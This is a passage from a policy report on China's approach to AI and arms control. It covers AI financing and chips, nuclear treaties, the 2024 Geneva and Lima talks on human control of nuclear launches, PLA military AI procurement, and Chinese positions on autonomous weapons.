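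Di describes Chinese companies as more like skilled craftsmen. They sell AI that makes mines, ports and hospitals more efficient, and they earn money from customers instead of relying on investors' expectations. Di believes American chip controls have reached a stalemate, so data and cash flow will decide the contest. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and whichever country's AI collects their data and money will improve faster.

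Di therefore wants China to get its AI into as many countries as possible, using subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure, and selling at a loss where necessary. Di also wants Chinese labs to keep giving models away, and compares the strategy to Mao's "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the communists gained strength in rural areas before attacking the centres of power.

This plan has a gap, because an open-weight model that a customer runs on its own computers sends neither data nor money back to China. By July 2026 people had downloaded Chinese open models more than ten billion times, according to the industry ministry, but only paid services built on them would produce the cash flow Di is counting on. Some of that money may be coming in, as Graylin reports that Chinese labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, partly because customers at home pay little for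 text-based AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS, who introduces the English translation, adds that China may have an AI bubble of its own, which seems to concern Di less.

Di is much more pessimistic about employment. Earlier machines created new jobs as they destroyed old ones, but Di expects AI and robots to replace workers without creating many new roles, because robots will even build and repair other robots. Di predicts that work will become a privilege and that governments will give the most to the groups they fear most.

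This is somewhat at odds with Di's doubts about superintelligence. AI that makes most people's labour unnecessary would already count as AGI under the definition Graylin heard in Shanghai. A Chinese strategist can apparently dismiss the American quest as mysticism and still expect something that many Americans would call AGI. Chinese officials may hold both views too. If so, their silence about AGI does not mean they expect AI to stay weak.

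### Money and chips

Chinese AI companies have much less financing than American ones. In May 2026 OpenAI was valued at nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion each, according to Sheehan. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance fund their own labs, so spending is a better guide. UBS analysts estimated that capital spending by China's internet leaders was about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent (Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

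Chinese labs are also short of staff. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Qian warns foreigners against treating Beijing's plans as achievements. That caution is sensible for the AI Plus targets too.

The gap in chips is smaller than the gap in money. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, although the American ones were more powerful on average. A cluster of 100,000 processors would use about 2% of China's total. ChinaTalk reported in early 2025 that nobody in China was building one that large, and that many Chinese chips sat underused in small, scattered data centres. Moving them would be expensive, and many are too old to be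 much use for training, but a government racing to build general AI would probably have tried to bring the better ones together.

State finance shows a similar pattern. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. That is $28 billion a year, more than the value of a typical listed lab. But the programme covers chips, robotics, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as AI models. Washington can restrict China's supply of chips, but it does not decide what Chinese state banks fund. Even with more money, though, the labs could not have bought advanced chips at home, although until November 2026 they could have rented them abroad.

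### Choice or shortage?

Chan proposes three signs that would indicate Beijing is racing to AGI: a rush to import Nvidia chips, a takeover of private companies' computing power, and a shift from open to closed models. None was visible when Chan wrote in February 2026. The first is still absent, since officials went on to hold back most of the H200 chips that companies wanted.

The other two have become less clear. By July the state owned part of DeepSeek, according to Graylin and colleagues. In October the commerce and science ministries proposed export limits on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and computing clusters, according to 联合早报's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. The Commerce Ministry justified the limits by citing the danger of attacks on sensitive systems. The proposal exempts anything already public through open-source release, so labs can probably keep publishing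 most models, but Beijing now treats some AI know-how as worth guarding.

China's earlier policies support the view that its focus on adoption is a choice. It launched a similar "Internet Plus" plan in 2015, seven years before the chip controls, and its earlier AI policy favoured facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation. But few governments were planning for AGI then, which weakens this evidence. According to Mint, the controls have since discouraged many Chinese companies from pursuing the most advanced AI and pushed them towards everyday uses.

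Running AI for millions of users also takes a lot of computing power, so a shortage of chips does not necessarily favour adoption. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a Chinese argument for buying H200s on the grounds that, without them, companies can neither train quickly nor deploy widely. Training and deployment compete for chips, as Lin's complaint about customers shows, so the best test of which has priority is who gets the next batch.

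Companies have tended to choose training, as DeepSeek did when it limited its chatbot. This supports Remler on the labs. The government's record is mixed, since it let in few H200s but wanted companies to save them for training.

Huawei's new Atlas 950 system, which links up to 8,192 of its chips, should provide clearer evidence of whether China is racing to general AI. Paul Triolo expects the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecoms operators and other state firms, and expects independent labs to wait longer. If officials keep sending domestic chips to those first users as supply grows, they will be choosing adoption even though it holds back frontier research. If they direct the chips to DeepSeek or another favoured lab for ever-larger training runs, their earlier restraint was mostly due to a chip shortage.

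The evidence so far suggests that Chinese companies want AGI, while the government wants strong models but has not organised its money or chips around reaching AGI first. Beijing could still object to many limits. A cap on a country's total computing power would restrict the AI Plus plan's use of AI in factories and phones as well as AGI research, because the same data centres serve both. A cap on single training runs, set above anything Chinese labs can now manage, would have almost no effect on the plan. Beijing's response to an offer like that would be better evidence of its interest in AGI than its policy documents are.

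## Nuclear arms control and the 2024 talks on AI

American governments were asking China to limit its nuclear weapons long before they worried about its AI. China has signed treaties against nuclear tests and chemical weapons, but it has always refused to cap its number of warheads. When the United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, Chinese officials had little interest in discussing AI that escapes human control. But that November, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

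### Treaties that China joined

For more than two decades China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly. The treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. China joined in March 1992 as one of the five, because it had tested a bomb before 1967. It had to pursue negotiations on disarmament but accepted no limit on its arsenal. Membership also helped to end its diplomatic isolation after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. France had already said it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five outside the treaty.

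China made a bigger sacrifice when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban preserved the American lead in knowledge of how warheads behave. Chinese leaders reduced this disadvantage by first finishing a series of tests, the last one eight weeks before they signed. Their negotiators also made inspections harder to start by securing a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve each one.

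Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban treaty, which has never come into force. China has still let the treaty's organisation certify monitoring stations on its territory, most recently one in Kunming in August 2025, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. The office also maintains that China has always kept its promise not to test. American officials allege that China has resumed testing, and the two sides met quietly during 2026 to discuss the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

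China has gone furthest in accepting inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections, more than any other member, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. Chinese leaders can evidently tolerate foreign inspectors in commercial plants when every member faces the same ban and an international body sends the inspectors. In the white paper, China also supports adding a verification system to the treaty against biological weapons. The United States rejected a draft of such a system in 2001, so China gives up little by offering its support.

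### Why China refuses a limit on warheads

In January 2026 China had about 620 nuclear warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute quoted in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. The American and Russian figures include retired warheads, but the gap is very large even without them.

In *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* (2020), Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains why this gap makes the obvious formulas for an agreement unworkable. He thinks Beijing could accept equal numbers but Washington could not. A freeze would leave China permanently behind, and proportional cuts would do little for its security. Chinese planners worry that an American first strike would destroy most of their weapons and that missile defences would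 stop the rest. If such a strike destroyed nine in ten Chinese warheads, about 62 would survive from today's arsenal. If both countries had first halved their forces, only 31 would survive, and the United States would still have some 2,500.

Missile defence matters to Beijing at least as much as the number of American warheads. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese arms control specialist, calls it the development that most alarms Chinese security experts. For years American officials told them that US missile defences were not directed at China, but the Trump administration's planned Golden Dome system has made that harder to believe. One Chinese analyst quoted in the essay notes that Washington has for the first time publicly aimed its strategic missile defences at rivals of similar strength.

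China's official position is that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions", and that the others will join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The white paper gives no number at which conditions would be ripe, so Beijing can keep refusing however far the largest arsenals shrink. China offers promises about its behaviour instead. Under its no-first-use policy, it undertakes never to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does, and in 1994 it sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty under which all five would promise the same. Foreigners often ask China to disclose more about its forces. China responds in the white paper that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present, but inspectors cannot verify intentions.

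China's argument that its arsenal is small is also getting weaker. China probably had fewer than 300 operational warheads in 2019, so it has roughly doubled its force in seven years. According to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026), the white paper says China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but American intelligence reports that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases.

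Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that fear of American weapons explains China's nuclear build-up. American forces have improved gradually, while China began three large silo fields at the same time. Shortly before foreign researchers discovered the silos, senior Chinese experts, some of them military, were arguing that China's existing nuclear force was largely credible. Russia shares China's worry about missile defence but responded with new kinds of delivery system instead of rows of silos, although it already had a large arsenal. If American weapons were the cause, Beijing had every reason to say so, but state media claimed the silos were windmills.

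Zhao concludes that Xi, moved by both insecurity and ambition, believes a larger nuclear force will make Washington accept China as it is. The Brookings essay gives the more conventional explanation, that China wants more warheads so that some would survive an attack. The speed of the build-up fits Zhao's explanation better. If he is right, American restraint on missile defence would not be enough to persuade Xi to limit China's warheads, because he wants them partly to change American attitudes.

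A limit need not lock China into inferiority, though. In 2020 Zhao proposed a single ceiling on launchers that would count China's many medium-range missiles together with American long-range missiles and bombers, a measure by which China, Russia and the United States had similar totals. A simpler version would use the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers in New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar cited in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, says China would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could accept such a ceiling without giving up anything it now has, which was also the attraction of a cap on AI training runs set above what Chinese labs can manage.

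Either ceiling would need to be verified. According to Zhao, many Chinese experts fear that a technologically stronger partner could cheat without China noticing, and that inspections would help that partner spy. Zhao attributes some of this scepticism to inexperience, because China has never negotiated a treaty of this kind with the United States. Its earlier nuclear exchanges with the United States were discouraging. In the early 1990s China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site, but Washington withdrew its promise of a return visit to Nevada, according to Brookings. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs.

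### The suspended talks and China's latest position

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023. The Americans pressed for more openness about China's forces and for measures to reduce the risk of war, but made little progress. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced that China would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). The ministry said that the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that responsibility lay fully with the Americans (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

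The bargaining explanation predicts that China would stop one negotiation because of a separate dispute. But China gave up little by stopping these talks, since the Americans mainly wanted disclosures from China, and the move did not end the arms sales. Beijing has used the tactic on more valuable channels too. It cut off high-level military communications in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore them only in November 2023, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Those channels exist to prevent accidents during a crisis. Beijing could cut off an emergency line for AI in the same way, just when the two governments needed it.

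In the autumn of 2026, China still firmly refused to negotiate over numbers of nuclear weapons. After Trump said he was discussing denuclearisation with China and Russia, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied on 16 October that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

On 19 November Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no date and did not mention limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Mao Ning had repeated that demand a month earlier, so the omission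 is weak evidence of a change. On the morning of 19 November, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons. Trump is the only source for this offer, but if his account is accurate, Beijing has for the first time put a number on the American cuts it wants, which would leave the United States with about five times as many warheads as China.

### Two meanings of strategic stability

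American officials have often asked China for talks on "strategic stability", but the two countries define the term differently. In Western usage, it means that neither side would gain by striking first or racing to build more weapons. This usually depends on mutual vulnerability, where each country knows that the other could retaliate after any attack.

Many Chinese nuclear experts use "strategic stability" in this way, but according to Zhao their political leaders never have. The leaders mean the stability of the whole relationship, which they believe requires above all that the United States accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist with it peacefully and respect what Beijing calls its core interests, including Taiwan. Chinese officials have therefore told the Americans with increasing clarity that the political relationship must improve before nuclear talks can. Biden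 and Xi agreed in November 2021 to advance discussion of strategic stability, but almost three years later Zhao found little progress.

The Brookings essay describes the same division among scholars. A holistic school, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, treats nuclear weapons as one of many things that keep relations between states stable. A narrower school, made up of technical experts and some military scholars, focuses on the incentives to attack first or to build more weapons. The essay, written by a member of the narrower school, concedes that the holistic school has more influence on foreign policy practitioners. Americans thus find it easiest to talk to the experts whose definition has less influence. Zhao adds that Xi's government has increasingly sidelined these experts, and that many of them still do not understand the military reason for the build-up.

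In May 2026 American officials adopted the Chinese leaders' phrase when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's visit to Beijing announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" built on fairness and reciprocity. By November the Chinese version had added respect, which covers Taiwan and China's political system, and was based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026). Mao Ning used the phrase there to answer a question about technology restrictions rather than missiles.

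Officials who think in the narrow sense can discuss AI as a technical danger, for example that software might misread a radar signal and start a war. The Chinese delegation at Geneva in 2024 behaved more like officials who think in the broad sense, who want to know what the United States is doing about chips and Taiwan before they agree to anything.

### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, south of San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. At that meeting, the two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about setting up a channel for AI emergencies and authorised officials to start work.

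American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought a large delegation and had high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

The Los Angeles Times does not identify the four, and their account reads like an American one. China's short official statement at the time supports half of it, since it also recorded a complaint about American restrictions on Chinese AI. The statement acknowledged that AI brings risks but did not mention loss of control. The Foreign Ministry had sent its head of North American affairs to lead the delegation, an official who would raise export controls at almost any meeting with Americans. The choice suggests that Beijing saw the Geneva talks more as part of managing the United States than as a technical discussion.

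Sullivan, the former Biden adviser, later gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations for the Chinese attitude. He said Chinese officials see any American initiative that would limit a capability "as being a trap". They also found American talk of AI escaping human control "a bit abstract", he said, and not very relevant to how they expected to use AI. The two explanations support each other, because an official who thinks a danger is imaginary will look for another reason a rival keeps bringing it up. Remler, who was at Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were so unaware of the risks.

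### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met for the last time on 16 November 2024 in Lima, 11 days after Trump won the American election. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The same phrase appears in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). According to USIP, China had never made such a statement before.

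The American readout contains two further points: the presidents saw a need to address the risks of AI systems, and they wanted military AI developed "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout omits both, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published about four hours later, includes them. Beijing therefore accepted all three points but included only the nuclear one in its main readout.

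The sentence on nuclear weapons applies only to the decision to use them, and neither government has defined human control. The Los Angeles Times describes the deal as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than the text. AI could sort the satellite data, judge whether an attack had begun and recommend a response, and both countries would still be complying as long as a person gave the order. An American policy review in 2022 went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out.

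This gap matters because China is investing in those earlier steps. The 2025 white paper says China is improving early warning, command and control, and rapid response. Zhao reports growing Chinese interest in launching under attack, which means firing after detecting enemy missiles but before they land. A leader in that position has minutes to decide and depends almost entirely on the warning system's reports. If AI runs that system, a human decision may amount to approving the system's output.

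The statement also leaves out conventional weapons, including autonomous ones, and the frontier models that the Americans had tried to discuss in Geneva. It has no legal force, includes no means of verifying compliance, and does not commit either government to further talks.

### Why Lima succeeded where Geneva failed

The Geneva and Lima meetings had different purposes. American officials said before Geneva that they were not seeking specific results, so the Chinese delegation had no text to reject. In Lima, the presidents endorsed a single sentence that their staff had already negotiated. Its terms were also far easier for China to accept than earlier nuclear limits.

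| | Warhead cap (refused) | Test ban (signed 1996) | Lima statement (agreed 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to China | Would end its build-up | Moderate, after a last series of tests | Almost none |
| Symmetry | Preserves the US lead unless Washington cuts deeply | Same rule for all, but the US keeps its lead in test data | Same rule and same effect for both |
| Verification | Inspections or satellite surveillance | Monitoring stations, with inspections once in force | None |
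| Existing Chinese policy | Conflicts with it | Required a change | Matches it |

Asked in Lima how urgent the danger was, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China did give up one theoretical option, a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders, which might appeal to a country that fears a first strike. But the Party has never been willing to let anyone else control its weapons. The white paper describes nuclear command as highly centralised under the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

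The statement applies equally to a country with 620 warheads and one with 5,000, because it concerns who decides to use them. It does not cover chips, compute or AI research, where China is behind. It also did not require China to admit inspectors, which made agreement easy but means that the Americans cannot tell whether China is complying. They have to rely on China's own interest, which is probably strong, in keeping software out of the decision to launch.

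Human control of nuclear launches also fitted Chinese policy. A country that promises never to strike first has less need for an instant, automated response than a country that might have to fire on warning, although a policy of launching under attack would reduce that difference. Chinese scholars already agreed that humans should make the decision. The Brookings essay, written after Trump announced Golden Dome in 2025, says the two countries face "no major obstacles" to a consensus on this point. It does not mention that their presidents had already announced one. The omission suggests that little had followed from the announcement.

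None of this explains why China agreed when it did. The sentence would have required just as little and applied just as equally to both sides at Woodside a year earlier, but Sullivan told reporters that the two sides "did not have this agreement" then. In September 2024, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul signed a declaration on military AI that called for human control over nuclear decisions, and China declined to endorse it. Asked what had changed by November, Sullivan said he could not speak for the Chinese. Unlike the November agreement, the Seoul text covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself, as the American policy of 2022 had, and an American ally hosted the conference. Trump's election may also have mattered, since Xi told Biden in Lima that China wanted a smooth transition, and a harmless agreement with the departing president was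 a way to show it.

### Testing Sullivan's trap

Xi's agreement to the Lima statement suggests that Chinese leaders do not treat every American proposal for a limit as a trap. Xi was suspicious of the United States when he agreed to it. According to the main Chinese readout, he told Biden at the same meeting that containing China was "unwise, unacceptable and bound to fail", and he criticised the American policy of strict controls on a few technologies. Biden defended the controls, and Xi got no relief on chips in return for his agreement. When Washington tightened its chip controls 16 days later, Beijing retaliated with its ban on mineral exports but did not withdraw from the Lima statement.

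The Lima statement shows that Beijing can believe the United States is trying to contain China and still reach an agreement with Washington. In this case, it did not hold out for concessions. But Sullivan was talking about limits on capabilities, and the statement does not limit any. A stricter test would be whether China accepts a limit that requires a real sacrifice, preferably a limit that the United States did not sponsor.

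Countries have tried for decades, through the UN disarmament conference in Geneva, to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. China says it supports the idea. But for two decades it has refused to give up the option of producing more, according to Zhao's 2020 paper, because it fears American superiority in space and may need a larger arsenal. China therefore resisted a major limit on its weapons program even under UN auspices, yet in 1996 it signed a nuclear test ban that also imposed a major limit and had strong American support. In both cases the content of the limit seems to have mattered more than who proposed it. This fits the explanation that China resists limits because it wants to catch up better than the explanation that it sees them as American containment.

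These cases are old, and the leaders who signed the test ban had a less hostile view of the United States than Xi does, so Sullivan may well be right about the present leadership. Zhao also thinks that no Chinese leader can risk being seen to enter arms control talks under American pressure, and that would apply even if the proposed terms suited China. If so, suspicion of Washington does the most harm at the start, by keeping Chinese officials out of talks or making them use the talks to complain about chips.

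The Lima meeting could have led to a harder test of China's willingness to limit AI, but for almost a year and a half nobody in Washington asked Beijing to take a second step that would have required it to give something up. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they had a more laissez-faire view of AI and showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them and the two governments began discussing how to revive the talks.

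## Military AI and autonomous weapons

Biden and Xi's statement in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese armed forces want AI for almost everything else they do, from repairing aircraft to choosing targets, and diplomats at the United Nations have spent more than a decade discussing rules for some of these uses. The United States did not sponsor the main proposals and now votes against them, so if China also rejects them, it cannot be because they come from the United States.

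### What the Chinese military wants from AI

Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) describe modern warfare in three stages. Mechanisation gave armies engines and armour, and "informatisation" connected them with sensors and networks. In the third stage, "intelligentised" warfare (智能化战争), AI does much of the analysis and some of the fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and at the 2022 Party congress Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. The PLA is working on all three stages at once because it started late on the first two.

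Chinese commanders are interested in AI partly because of their shortcomings. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. For a decade its newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or cope with surprises. Software that sorts intelligence reports and proposes a plan might make up for some of these weaknesses.

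Procurement notices show what Chinese military units are trying to buy, at least openly. In 2021 researchers at CSET searched more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Autonomous vehicles, including drones, were the largest group, followed by systems for intelligence and surveillance. Other contracts were for predicting when equipment would break down, electronic warfare, training simulators, command software and automatic target recognition. The researchers estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

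A second CSET study, from September 2025, used 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards published in 2023 and 2024. State defence companies and research institutes were the biggest winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. Both studies cover only unclassified notices, so they probably miss the most sensitive projects, and a contract does not prove that the equipment works.

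Commercial language models now appear in such records too. In October 2025, Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Norinco, a state arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

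Buying from so many civilian firms has made foreign governments more suspicious. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that a government feels more threatened by another country's technology when it cannot tell civilian uses from military ones. Whether it can tell depends partly on the technology and partly on how far the other state can direct private companies and how closely its civilian and military industries are connected. For decades American officials approved sales to Chinese civilians and refused sales that would directly help the army. Kot thinks Xi's policy of merging the two sectors made that distinction hard to maintain, which helps explain why the chip controls now cover the whole country. Kot acknowledges that the thesis has only one case, but the CSET data support its description of China. The data also suggest a problem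 for arms control, since inspectors checking a limit on military AI might have to visit hundreds of ordinary software companies.

### The United States as rival, yardstick and model

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines what Chinese specialists write about military AI. It covers all 140 articles in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. They date from 1988 to 2022 and total more than 800,000 Chinese characters. The writers include officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, most of them at military institutes, universities and companies.

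Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they refer to it more often than to all other countries combined. They treat it first as a rival. In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US defence secretary, announced the "Third Offset", a strategy for using new technology to keep America's military lead. Many Chinese strategists saw this as an attempt to widen the gap with China and Russia. Wang Li, who worked for a state defence electronics company, wrote in 2017 that China urgently needed to catch up.

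These writers also measure Chinese progress against the United States, and they usually find China behind. Some think it also trails Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical use. They treat the United States as a model too, adopting American ideas such as drone swarms. The White House published two AI reports in 2016, China's State Council issued a national AI plan in July 2017, and foreign analysts noticed strong similarities between the plan and the reports.

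Some of the anxiety had little to do with American hostility. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading South Korean player at the board game Go in 2016. Hu Xiaofeng, who co-wrote the article and teaches at the PLA's National Defence University, argued elsewhere that an army can catch up in mechanisation by replacing equipment, but may never catch up if it falls behind in AI, because a war may not leave enough time. AlphaGo, a civilian program, seems to have alarmed Chinese officers about as much as a Pentagon strategy did, which fits the catch-up explanation better than the containment one.

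A few of the writers urge caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI too hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. Such warnings are rare in the Lancaster sample, but a 2024 CSET review of dozens of Chinese journal articles found many experts worried about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The two studies probably differ because they chose articles differently. People who put "intelligent" and "military" in a title tend to be enthusiastic about military AI, as the Lancaster study partly acknowledges.

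The Lancaster study ends in 2022, before Chinese officers had learned from drone warfare in Ukraine or had capable language models of their own. It suggests American officials could use their influence to spread safe practices, since Chinese officers follow what the US military does. That seems plausible for training manuals and testing standards, but China has not followed the American lead at the United Nations.

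### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members, including China, Russia and the United States, decide by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

In April 2018 Chinese delegates said they wanted a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which each country would regulate in its own way. An unacceptable weapon would have all five characteristics below. The right-hand column applies them to a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks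 any it finds without human approval, but that its operator can recall.

| Condition | China's definition | The recallable drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Meets it |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Arguably does not meet it, since the operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | Once it has started, nobody can stop it | Does not meet it |
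| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Does not meet it, since it attacks only tanks |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | Does not meet it, if its software is fixed |

The drone falls outside the ban because it can be recalled, even though no person approves any of its attacks. It would still fall outside the ban if its designers let it learn during missions, because a weapon must have all five features to be banned. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reports that when Canada questioned the definition in July 2022, China insisted that the five features had to be taken together.

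If the drone could not be recalled but still attacked only tanks and did not learn, China's ban still would not cover it. It would not be acceptable either, because China says that humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The working paper does not explain what should happen to weapons that are neither banned nor acceptable. This gap matters because armies want autonomous drones largely for places where the enemy is jamming radio signals, and jamming would also block an order to return.

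The ban would add little to existing law. A weapon that kills indiscriminately is already illegal under the laws of war, and few commanders would want one they could not stop or predict. Chinese delegates quoted in an online post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, do not think their definition is narrow, because they expect technology to advance quickly enough to make such weapons a real danger.

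Other proposals would ban more. In 2022, seven European countries proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. That would probably cover the drone that cannot be recalled but not the one that can. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly, so a drone targeting soldiers would be illegal even if its operator could recall it.

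The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds that China kept the five conditions unchanged through the 2025 talks. It describes this position as comfortable for Beijing, which can defend human control in principle while leaving room for weapons that a person only supervises. It adds that China discloses very little about how it reviews the legality of its new weapons, although other major powers also disclose little.

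China's working paper cites one encouraging precedent, the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers. China accepted the ban even though a Chinese arms company had been marketing a laser designed to damage eyesight earlier that year. Beijing has therefore given up a conventional weapon it could already build, although, unlike military AI, that weapon was not central to its plans.

### Votes, summits and signatures

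China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's general views on military AI in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (December 2021). Li Song, the ambassador who presented it, said that countries, "especially great powers", should show restraint in developing AI weapons, and that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. The United States, Japan and others blocked progress towards binding rules at the conference where Li presented the paper, according to The Japan Times (2021).

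Since then governments have discussed the subject at the Geneva talks, in the UN General Assembly and at a series of summits on military AI that began in The Hague. The table gives the positions of both countries. Vote counts show countries in favour, against and abstaining. The First Committee is the General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a vote.

| Event | China | United States | Result |
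|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, December 2021 | Urged restraint | Opposed binding rules that month | No new rules |
| Hague summit, February 2023 | Endorsed the text | Endorsed the text | Non-binding call to action |
| General Assembly vote to request a report on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | In favour | 152–4–11 |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Declined to endorse | Endorsed the text | Non-binding blueprint |
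| First Committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Abstained | Against | 156 in favour |
| Chinese white paper on arms control, November 2025 | Restated its position | Not involved | No new commitment |
| General Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Abstained | Against | 118–9–44 |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Declined to sign | Declined to sign | 35 of 85 countries signed |
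| First Committee vote on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Abstained | Against | 163–5–9 |
| CCW review conference, November 2026 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus but opposed binding rules | Two more years of work |

The American position changed much more than the Chinese one. Under Biden, the United States preferred voluntary rules and tried to lead in writing them. At the Hague summit it launched a declaration on responsible military AI, which dozens of countries joined but China did not. Under Trump, the United States has voted against UN resolutions on the subject. China abstained both when the United States voted in favour and when the United States voted against, so it was neither copying American diplomacy nor simply opposing it.

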